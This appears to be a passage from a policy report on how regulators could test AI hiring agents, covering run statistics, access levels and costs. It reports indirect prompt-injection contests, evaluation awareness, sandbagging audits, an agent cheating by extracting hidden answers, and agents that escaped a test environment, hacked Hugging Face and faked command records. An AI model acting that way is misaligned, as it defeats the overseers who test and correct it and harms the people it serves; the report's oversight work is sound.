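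The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the three errors within five weeks and added warnings, but did not change the stored numbers. Liu's check took only a few days and did not require running agents or calling models. A second person could check an authority's test with as little effort if the authority kept complete records. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the scorer judged, marking which program wrote each line of a trace, and using a fixed version of the scoring software. A fixed version matters because a newer scorer can change old results. On the second leaderboard, rescoring four saved files with a newer version lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

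### Paying people to attack agents

Testers who write all the hostile instructions themselves will miss tricks that other people would try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest designed to find more of these tricks. An indirect prompt injection is a hostile instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a CV. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for prizes worth $40,000 in total. British and American government institutes took part alongside several AI companies.

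Each of the 41 scenarios stopped an agent's job just before it read outside material. The attacker could write text in only one marked place. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then receive a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

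An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program looked for the harmful action among the agent's tool calls, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it. An authority could test the hiring agent the same way, with a program to detect leaked files and a language model to assess what the agent then told the recruiter.

The attackers succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the ranking is out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful.

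These rates would overstate the danger from an ordinary job applicant. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas an applicant would have to guess how the hiring agent works. But even a low success rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. At 0.5 percent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and real attackers also learn from their failures.

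The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout, and the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. An authority could therefore never establish that the hiring agent is safe from all hidden instructions. It could only find failures or estimate how often the agent resists a particular set of attacks.

The prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, but that excludes the platform, the staff and the use of the models. Most generalist authorities could not organise such a contest, but they could reuse parts of it. The organisers published their test software and 95 successful attacks on an open model. None of these attacks worked on the closed models in the contest, so resisting them is only weak evidence that an agent is secure. The British and American institutes received the full data, which would be a better source if the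 institutes were willing to share it.

An earlier contest on the same platform let participants converse with the agent over several turns. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user gets an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Such attacks also matter for the hiring agent, because it exchanges emails with applicants and each reply gives an attacker another chance.

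### When a model recognises the test

A model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than usual, the authority gets a reassuring result that doesn't reflect how the model behaves with employers and applicants.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple statistical classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for every model would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.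 The paper also reports that evaluation awareness appears to grow with model size.

This internal difference does not prove that a model behaves differently in tests. The classifier may also have picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts. But because the model might behave differently in tests, a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. If the hiring agent leaks files in a realistic test, the authority has found a fault whether or not the model recognised the test, but if it leaks nothing, the authority can't be sure that it would be as careful in a real recruitment.

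The law lets authorities buy the agent under a cover identity, which helps them conceal a test, but the model can still detect one that looks artificial. Two nearly identical CVs in the same recruitment are an obvious clue, as are an employer with no website and two hundred applicants with no trace online. Testers could put the two CVs in each pair into separate recruitments with the same competitors, and add the spelling mistakes and odd career gaps found in real CVs. They still couldn't confirm from outside that the model hadn't detected the test.

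### How many runs are enough

An agent that passes 20 runs may still fail quite often. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because an agent with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* runs, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3.

| Runs without a failure | Approximate upper limit on the failure rate |
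|---|---|
| 20 | 15 percent |
| 60 | 5 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

An authority would need about 300 runs of each scenario without a leak to show that the hiring agent leaks files in less than 1 percent of recruitments. A single leak in those 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. The testers would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further leaks, to bring the limit back under 1 percent. They should decide on the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result is satisfactory misuses the formula.

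Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs. Suppose the old version fails in 5 percent of runs and the provider's update reduces this to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the authority would need about 590 runs of each version. It would expect about 30 failures from the old version and 12 from the new one. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. About 60 runs per version are enough to tell a 30 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one.

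To test for bias, the authority would compare rankings rather than count failures. The number of matched pairs it needs is about 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)², where *d* is the average difference in ranking it wants to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between pairs. If a foreign name lowers an applicant by two places on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 places, the authority needs about 440 pairs. If the standard deviation is twice as large, it needs four times as many. A short pilot can estimate the standard deviation.

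The provider will probably also ask how many comparisons the authority made. If officials test twenty groups of names separately at the 5 percent level, and the comparisons are independent, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the agent treats every group equally. They can reduce this risk by choosing one or two main comparisons beforehand or applying a stricter threshold.

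At the leaderboard's average price, 300 runs would cost about $550 and the comparison of two versions about $2,200. The hiring agent's price could be quite different, since one run may involve two hundred CVs and many web searches. An undercover official would pay the provider's subscription price and could run into a usage limit. An invented firm that recruited 590 times in a month would also attract attention, so the authority would have to spread the runs over several accounts.

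### Why 300 runs may count as 30

The 3/*n* rule works only if the runs are independent samples of the situations that matter, and repeats of one task are not. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. However often testers repeated a task that the agent always passed, they would not have learned that it failed others.

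Suppose the authority writes 30 different hidden instructions and runs the hiring agent ten times with each, for a total of 300 runs. If each instruction either always works or never works, the authority has only 30 independent observations. If no run fails, the test then limits the failure rate to about 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

Most cases will lie in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent runs, and the upper limit is about 5.5 percent. The authority would learn more about hidden instructions in general by testing 300 different ones once each. It still needs some repeats to show whether a particular failure is reproducible, which a provider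 is sure to dispute.

Even 300 different instructions cover only the kinds of attack the testers could think of, and a real attacker looks for one they missed.

### Why an update can void the result

A test result applies only to the version that the authority tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced the weights of a model available at the same address without notifying customers. If this happened halfway through a two-week test of the hiring agent, the authority would mix results from two systems and might never know. Repeating the same few control tasks every day could reveal a large change in behaviour, but not a small one.

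The authority doesn't have to repeat every test after each update. Sixty runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5 percent, which is enough to catch a serious deterioration. Confirming a modest improvement takes many more runs. If the provider says it has cut the failure rate from 5 to 2 percent, the authority needs 590 runs of the old version and 590 of the new one. The old version may no longer exist by then, so the authority should complete its runs before it tells the provider what it has found.

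### Long jobs are expensive to test

METR runs every task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. This should take a day in theory, but it takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR has done this many times, so an authority running its first test should expect to take longer.

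METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports an agent's "time horizon", the length of task the agent completes half the time. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November 2026 it added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

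METR pays skilled people to do its test tasks so that it knows how long they take, which is expensive when the tasks are long. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Open-ended work is also hard to score, because a program cannot simply check the answer.

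A market surveillance authority can avoid much of this expense because it doesn't need to time any humans. It wants to know whether the hiring agent breaks a rule, not how difficult a job the agent can finish. The length of the job still matters, because longer runs cost more and produce longer traces, and some faults may appear only late in the work. If the hiring agent keeps notes from one recruitment to the next, the authority might have to simulate ten recruitments in a row to find out whether an early bias grows stronger. Each sequence would count as one run.

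AI can help score tests but is less ready to design them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR needs tests that advance research, but a model might do better at writing two hundred plausible CVs for a test. An authority would still need someone who can decide what to test and recognise a bad design.

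### Teams of agents

A provider may sell the hiring agent as one product but build it from several agents, with one to read CVs, another to search the web and a third to write the emails. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to test such a product as a whole.

The researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a balance. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between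 fewer false stories and more views. The researchers usually ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

| Model | Sepsis: how far the team's safety score fell below the single agent's | News: the same gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
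| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

The safety score for sepsis is the share of cases that the software caught, so the gap of 59 points amounts to 59 of every 100 cases. Thirty runs are enough to detect a gap that large, but not to establish a gap of one point. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so an authority could not have predicted a team's behaviour by testing the single agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

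Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished software or to repair it when they noticed that it would harm patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

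The experiment covered only Anthropic's models, one of which also labelled the agents' conduct in the traces. Its forced choice between money and safety may also be starker than the choices agents face in most real jobs. Even so, a provider that has tested its CV reader, its search agent and its email writer separately has not shown that the combination is safe. An authority that tests the product from outside has no extra work to do, because it already runs all the agents together, but it will find it harder to work out which agent caused a failure.

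### Keeping the agent inside the test

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan, they did so to cheat on the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments.

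A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the staff on duty looked into the alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. Containment therefore requires both a technical barrier and someone who watches the runs, understands what an alert means and has the authority to stop the test, even if that wastes a week's work.

Testing the hiring agent would be much less dangerous than evaluating the hacking abilities of the most capable models. The more likely accident is that the agent emails a real person who shares a name with an invented applicant, or enters false information on a real website. The authority would be responsible for that, and might well also receive the victim's complaint.

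If an agent runs on the authority's own computers, the authority can cut it off from the outside world and supply a copy of whatever it needs. The authority can't do this with a hosted agent, because the agent and its web tool run on the provider's servers. It can still connect the agent only to dummy accounts, use addresses it controls, withhold any means of payment and limit the length of each run.

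### Which tests a generalist could run

The tests differ widely in the skill and money they need. The run counts below are for the hiring agent and assume that the runs are independent.

| Question | Runs | What makes it difficult | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its emails disclose that software wrote them? | 10 to 20 | Almost nothing | Any authority with a subscription |
| Does the stop button halt it in the middle of a job? | 10 to 20 | Checking what it had already sent | Any authority with a subscription |
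| Does a foreign name cost an applicant two places? | About 440 pairs | Realistic CVs and sound statistics | An authority with a statistician |
| Does it obey known kinds of hidden instruction in 1 percent of cases or more? | 300 per scenario | The test environment and the scoring | An authority with a programmer or a contractor |
| Has an update cut failures from 5 to 2 percent? | 590 per version | Getting enough runs of the old version | An authority with a programmer or a contractor |
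| Can skilled attackers defeat it? | Thousands of attempts | Finding and paying the attackers | A specialist institute |
| Does it become less fair over months of use? | Few, but very long | Simulating an employer over time | A specialist institute |
| Does it behave better when it recognises a test? | Depends on the method | Access to the inside of the model | A specialist institute with the developer's help |

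A generalist authority could start on the first two questions now and answer the next three with one or two technical people. The last three are beyond almost any authority that also has other duties, such as inspecting toys or handling complaints about security cameras.

An authority needs fewer test runs to find breaches than to certify an agent as safe. It takes 300 clean runs to show that the hiring agent leaks files less than 1 percent of the time. But if the agent leaks them in three of the first 20 runs, each with a different hidden instruction, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent. The authority doesn't yet know the rate precisely, but it can already reject a claim by the provider that such leaks happen less than once in a hundred recruitments.

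## What testers can find with different levels of access

Three leaks in 20 runs would give an authority good grounds to question the hiring agent's provider, but an official with an ordinary account would not know what caused them. A filter may have missed the hidden text, the agent may have had permission to open files it did not need, or the model may follow any instruction in a CV. Each cause needs a different repair, and the official would need more access to identify the cause.

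### Seven kinds of access

In the table's example, a small company's hiring agent runs on a larger firm's model. An authority could have several of these kinds of access at once.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Does the agent tell applicants that software wrote its emails? | Why does it tell some applicants but not others? | Anyone can buy one |
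| API with higher limits | Does it leak files in fewer than 1 percent of recruitments? | Does the version on the website behave the same way? | The small company |
| Traces and system instructions | Which web page did it read before it marked an applicant down? | Was that page the real reason? | The small company, perhaps without the model's full reasoning |
| Tool permissions and configuration | Can it open files from other recruitments? | Will it open them if a CV tells it to? | The small company and the employer |
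| A version with safeguards removed | Does the model obey hidden text when no filter catches it? | How often does the product on sale leak files? | Each firm, for its own safeguards |
| Model internals | Does the ranking depend on a gender the model has inferred? | Has any real applicant lost a place because of it? | The larger firm |
| The provider's test results and staff | Did anyone test for hidden instructions before the launch? | Which failures did nobody think to look for? | Each firm, for its own tests |

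Officials can sometimes learn more from the agent's settings than from running it. Singapore's AI safety institute notes in a joint study with South Korea (Singapore AISI, 2026) that agents may have access to more data than their task strictly requires, so that they can search it for the relevant parts. Suppose the hiring agent can open every past applicant's file but happens not to in 300 test runs. The runs would show no problem, but anyone who read the agent's list of permissions would notice the risk.

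Testing a version without safeguards can show how much the product depends on its filters. If the model follows every hidden instruction once the filter is off, one new trick that gets past the filter could expose all the applicants' files. But the product on sale would fail less often than the version without safeguards, so the authority would need to test both.

### The case against testing only from outside

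*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which lets them only give a system inputs and see its outputs. "White-box" access lets them inspect the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and retrain it. "Grey-box" access allows only some of this. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

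A major objection to black-box testing is that a model accepts a practically endless range of inputs. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can correct only the answers to the test cases. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

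With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs one by one. Retraining the model on a few examples can bring out abilities that its developer suppressed but did not remove. An auditor can also check whether a fact is represented in the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' political views. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be pandering. An auditor could look for an applicant's gender in the hiring agent's model in the same way, though finding it would not prove that the ranking depends on gender.

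The paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much each kind of access adds. Some of its clearest evidence comes from image models. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers and would benefit from better access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that testers may sometimes need stronger access but defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests reflect how the system would behave in practice and work with any underlying model. Both advantages matter to a market surveillance authority, which has to show what happens to applicants and may encounter a different model in every case.

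### What extra access added in experiments

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured what different tools add to testing. They trained 56 versions of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

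With ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had a second model write many varied texts for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped much less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but on models trained with example conversations they made almost no difference. One of these tools, meant to steer the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

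These results suggest that access to a model's internals doesn't always help, but they don't show that an ordinary user account is enough. The best tools were called "black-box", but they required control over the model's raw input, which a chat window doesn't offer, let alone a recruitment website. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, also sometimes failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so a skilled person might have learned more from the internals.

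Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners gave human investigators a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which performed worse than they could in certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, varied prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

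Retraining on a single correct example restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. Five models are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, though the game shows that specialists with deep access can still fail.

The strongest evidence that access to a model's internals helps testers concerns bias. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested language models on simulated decisions about credit, college admissions, court cases and medical diagnoses. They located a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as gender. They then removed explicit mentions of the trait from each case, strengthened or weakened the pattern, and recorded whether the decision changed. The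 decisions often depended substantially on the trait, even where tests that changed only the text had suggested little or no bias.

A matched-CV test of the hiring agent could miss the same kind of bias. If the two CVs differ only in the name, the test won't show whether the model infers gender from a women's football club or a career break. Cyberey and colleagues confirmed their result partly by changing the texts in a different way, which revealed bias that the usual test had missed. An authority without access to internals could therefore improve its test by varying indirect clues to gender in the CVs. This would also avoid a dispute over whether an artificially altered model resembles one that real applicants would meet.

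Access to traces can completely change a test result, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither number, but a tester who saw only the final answers wouldn't have known there was a problem.

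Some developers also measure how much better a monitor detects misbehaviour when it can read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, but they use different tasks and measures. The comparisons therefore don't give an authority a general figure for how much the reasoning would improve detection in its own tests.

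Testers also need to check the traces. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automatic detectors could follow their own rules correctly and still describe a trace in an incomplete or misleading way. Agents can also falsify the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. A provider should therefore record the hiring agent's actions with software that the agent cannot reach.

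The hiring agent's traces, instructions and permissions seem more useful than the model's weights for investigating most complaints about the agent. They are easier to read and relate directly to what the agent did, and the small company holds most of them.

### What agent developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for published information about 30 prominent agents but did not test them. From 95 candidates, they chose general-purpose products that could act with little supervision, needed no programming, and had either wide public interest or a major developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation, papers and demonstrations, as of 31 December 2025. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers made substantive comments.

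Researchers who reviewed 30 AI agents found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the lead author says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by writing about the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

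Business agents, the category closest to the hiring agent, had no public information in 66 percent of the safety fields, compared with 44 percent for chat agents. Many of their developers instead publish data security certificates, which don't show whether an agent obeys hidden instructions. Customers with ordinary accounts can sometimes get useful evidence, since ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces with visible reasoning.

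The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would not have included the hiring agent. It also doesn't show whether a developer ran no tests or kept its results private, because Staufer and colleagues could only look for published results. An authority can find out by demanding the results from the developer.

### What specialist evaluators get

Specialist evaluators can get access that no customer can buy, but usually only if the company agrees. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the centre can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*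 (2026) reports that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form.

Evaluators often have little time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. According to the paper, testers with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says OpenAI reported that its longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks. The versions OpenAI supplied included one without safety filters.

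METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it said OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public facts, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

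METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact non-public information, or leave the project without anyone outside learning of it. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it contested redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

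OpenAI set tighter limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It chose the dates and the seven questions that the three investigators could examine. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to its own infrastructure. The investigators had planned two days on its premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also gave them the roughly $400,000 of API credits they used to analyse the material with AI. Wijk and colleagues quoted over 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word.

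The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, as readers of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out. OpenAI replied that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Without it, the investigators couldn't rerun the agents under slightly different conditions to find out what had set off the attack.

### Access that an authority can compel

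An authority can choose its own questions, and a company can't end the investigation by withdrawing its cooperation. The AI Office can order access to a system, while a national authority can demand documents, technical data and, as a last resort, the source code of high-risk systems.

Compelled access can be slower. The outside investigators were at OpenAI by 29 July, less than three weeks after the attack. The AI Office was still collecting information about the summer's incidents through formal requests in October. An authority must also connect each demand to a rule the company may have broken. METR can follow up anything odd it notices in a model, but an official handling a complaint about foreign names has no obvious reason to demand the results of hacking tests.

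Voluntary and compulsory access can work together. A provider that knows an authority could order access may prefer to set up a test account voluntarily, and the authority can still use its formal powers if the account is inadequate.

### When the model belongs to another company

Even a cooperative provider may lack what a tester needs. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A small company that builds a recruitment agent on one of these models has no weights to show an official. The larger firm that developed the model may never have included recruitment in its safety tests, and may not know that the model is being used to rank job applicants.

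Staufer and colleagues describe this division in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the models. An outside firm has tested Breeze's security, but HubSpot has not published the method or results.

The two companies may also hold different parts of a trace. The small company can log the agent's searches and emails, but as an ordinary business customer it may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning as special access, and later restricted how much of its agents' reasoning investigators could publish. An authority that asks the small company for the full reasoning may therefore find that the company doesn't have it.

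The model can also change. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different suppliers, so an employer might use the hiring agent with a model that the small company tested only briefly. If a supplier replaces a model without notice, the small company's test records no longer describe its product, and its logs may record only the model name, which has not changed.

One advantage of the reliance on a few models is that a thorough examination of one could help with cases about many agents. However, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model may falsely reassure regulators, since risks also arise from an agent's tools and level of autonomy. Access would be simpler if the small company had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An authority could then keep its own copy and examine the model's internals without asking anyone for access.

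### Companies' objections and possible answers

The hiring agent's instructions and tool settings may be most of what the small company has created, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. The larger firm has more to lose. Charnock and colleagues explain that even partial information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, can help someone work out the model's design. Evaluators who work with several developers may carry knowledge from one to another, and a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outside testers also takes company staff time.

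A remote interface can let testers analyse a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let a tester calculate the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real one. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too risky.

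Testers can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Nuclear inspectors have long worked on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, according to Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, and escorts. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less likely than employees to pass on secrets, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This argument is weaker when an authority's own engineers keep leaving for jobs in industry.

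Traces also raise a privacy problem. A trace from a real recruitment may include CVs, emails and whatever the agent found online about each applicant. An authority can avoid handling most of this personal data by testing with invented applicants. If it has to investigate a real complaint, its officials could read the traces in a secure room and take away only the complainant's records and an anonymised comparison with other applicants.

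In a supervised test, the provider's engineers run the authority's tasks on their own equipment while officials watch. The provider can protect its secrets, and the officials can ask on the spot why a tool call failed. But the provider sees the tasks and controls which version is tested. The officials should therefore bring new CVs on the day and repeat some tasks they have already run from an undercover account. If the agent leaked files to a stranger in the undercover tests but never does so in the supervised ones, the officials should ask whether both tests used the same version.

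## What testing infrastructure agent oversight would require

An authority could test the hiring agent once with a subscription, some invented CVs and a good contractor. Testing agents every year is harder because changes to websites and models break the tests, providers learn what the testers look for, and the person who ran the last case may have left.

### Eight components

| Component | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
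|---|---|---|
| Maintained test environments | Supply working mailboxes, files and web pages | Every case starts with months of building |
| Secret task sets | Keep providers from preparing for the test | An agent passes because its maker knew the CVs |
| Computing budget | Pays for runs, scoring and any models the authority hosts | The team stops after 20 runs |
| Secure handling of traces | Protects personal data and trade secrets, and preserves the evidence | Providers withhold traces or dispute them |
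| Staff who build and read tests | Design tasks, find scoring errors and explain results | A broken test looks like a broken agent |
| Agreed pass criteria | Fix in advance what counts as a failure | The case turns into a dispute about the threshold |
| Retesting after updates | Shows whether a repair worked | The result describes a version nobody uses |
| Incident reports | Point the team to the agents most worth testing | The team repeats last year's tests |

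A secret test task may not stay secret once it is used. Every task for a hosted agent passes through the provider's servers, so a provider that searches its logs can find the invented CVs afterwards. If the case leads to a decision, the provider also has a right to see evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) added Article 75d, which gives companies access to the AI Office's file on negotiated terms and lets the office disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A testing team should therefore write many more tasks than one case needs and treat used tasks as known to the provider.

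Incident reports don't automatically reach every authority that could use them. Under the amended Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to that office. It passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. An authority in another country where employers use the same agent has no right to the report under that paragraph.

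Complaints can help regulators decide which agents to test. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Fetic, 2026), a statement to the German parliament, recommends that the Bundesnetzagentur search complaints for patterns and common causes. Ten complaints about strange rankings by agents built on the same model would be a good reason to test those agents, even though a single complaint may mean little.

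Authorities could build some test environments with companies. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) finds that regulators and companies often lack the technical infrastructure to learn together, and proposes "technical sandboxes" to provide it. Fetic wants Germany's regulatory sandbox to have enough money to run tests in simulated or real settings, in addition to the legal guidance the government planned. But companies hesitate to join sandboxes, partly because they fear penalties under other laws, such as medical device law. A provider that helps to build an environment also learns how it works, so the authority would have to write its enforcement tasks separately.

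### The cost of testing the hiring agent once

A budget for such a test has to use prices from other work in place of whatever the provider charges. The low estimate is €2 per run, based on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84. The high estimate is €20, because one run of the hiring agent covers two hundred CVs and many web searches.

The low case prices staff time at €67.60 an hour, the German government's rate for higher-service officials. The high case doubles it to €135.20, roughly the hourly cost of employing someone on £145,000 a year, which is the top of the range that Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised for technical staff. This comparison uses an exchange rate of €1.15 to the pound and adds 30 percent for employer costs. Both cases assume 1,600 working hours a year.

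The hours are estimates. The run counts come from the statistics for detecting bias, leaks and changes between versions.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to check disclosure and the stop button | 40 | 40 |
| Runs to compare 440 pairs of CVs | 88 | 880 |
| Runs with hidden instructions | 300 | 900 |
| Runs after an update | 60 | 1,180 |
| **Total runs** | **488** | **3,000** |
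| Hours to plan the test and set pass criteria | 80 | 200 |
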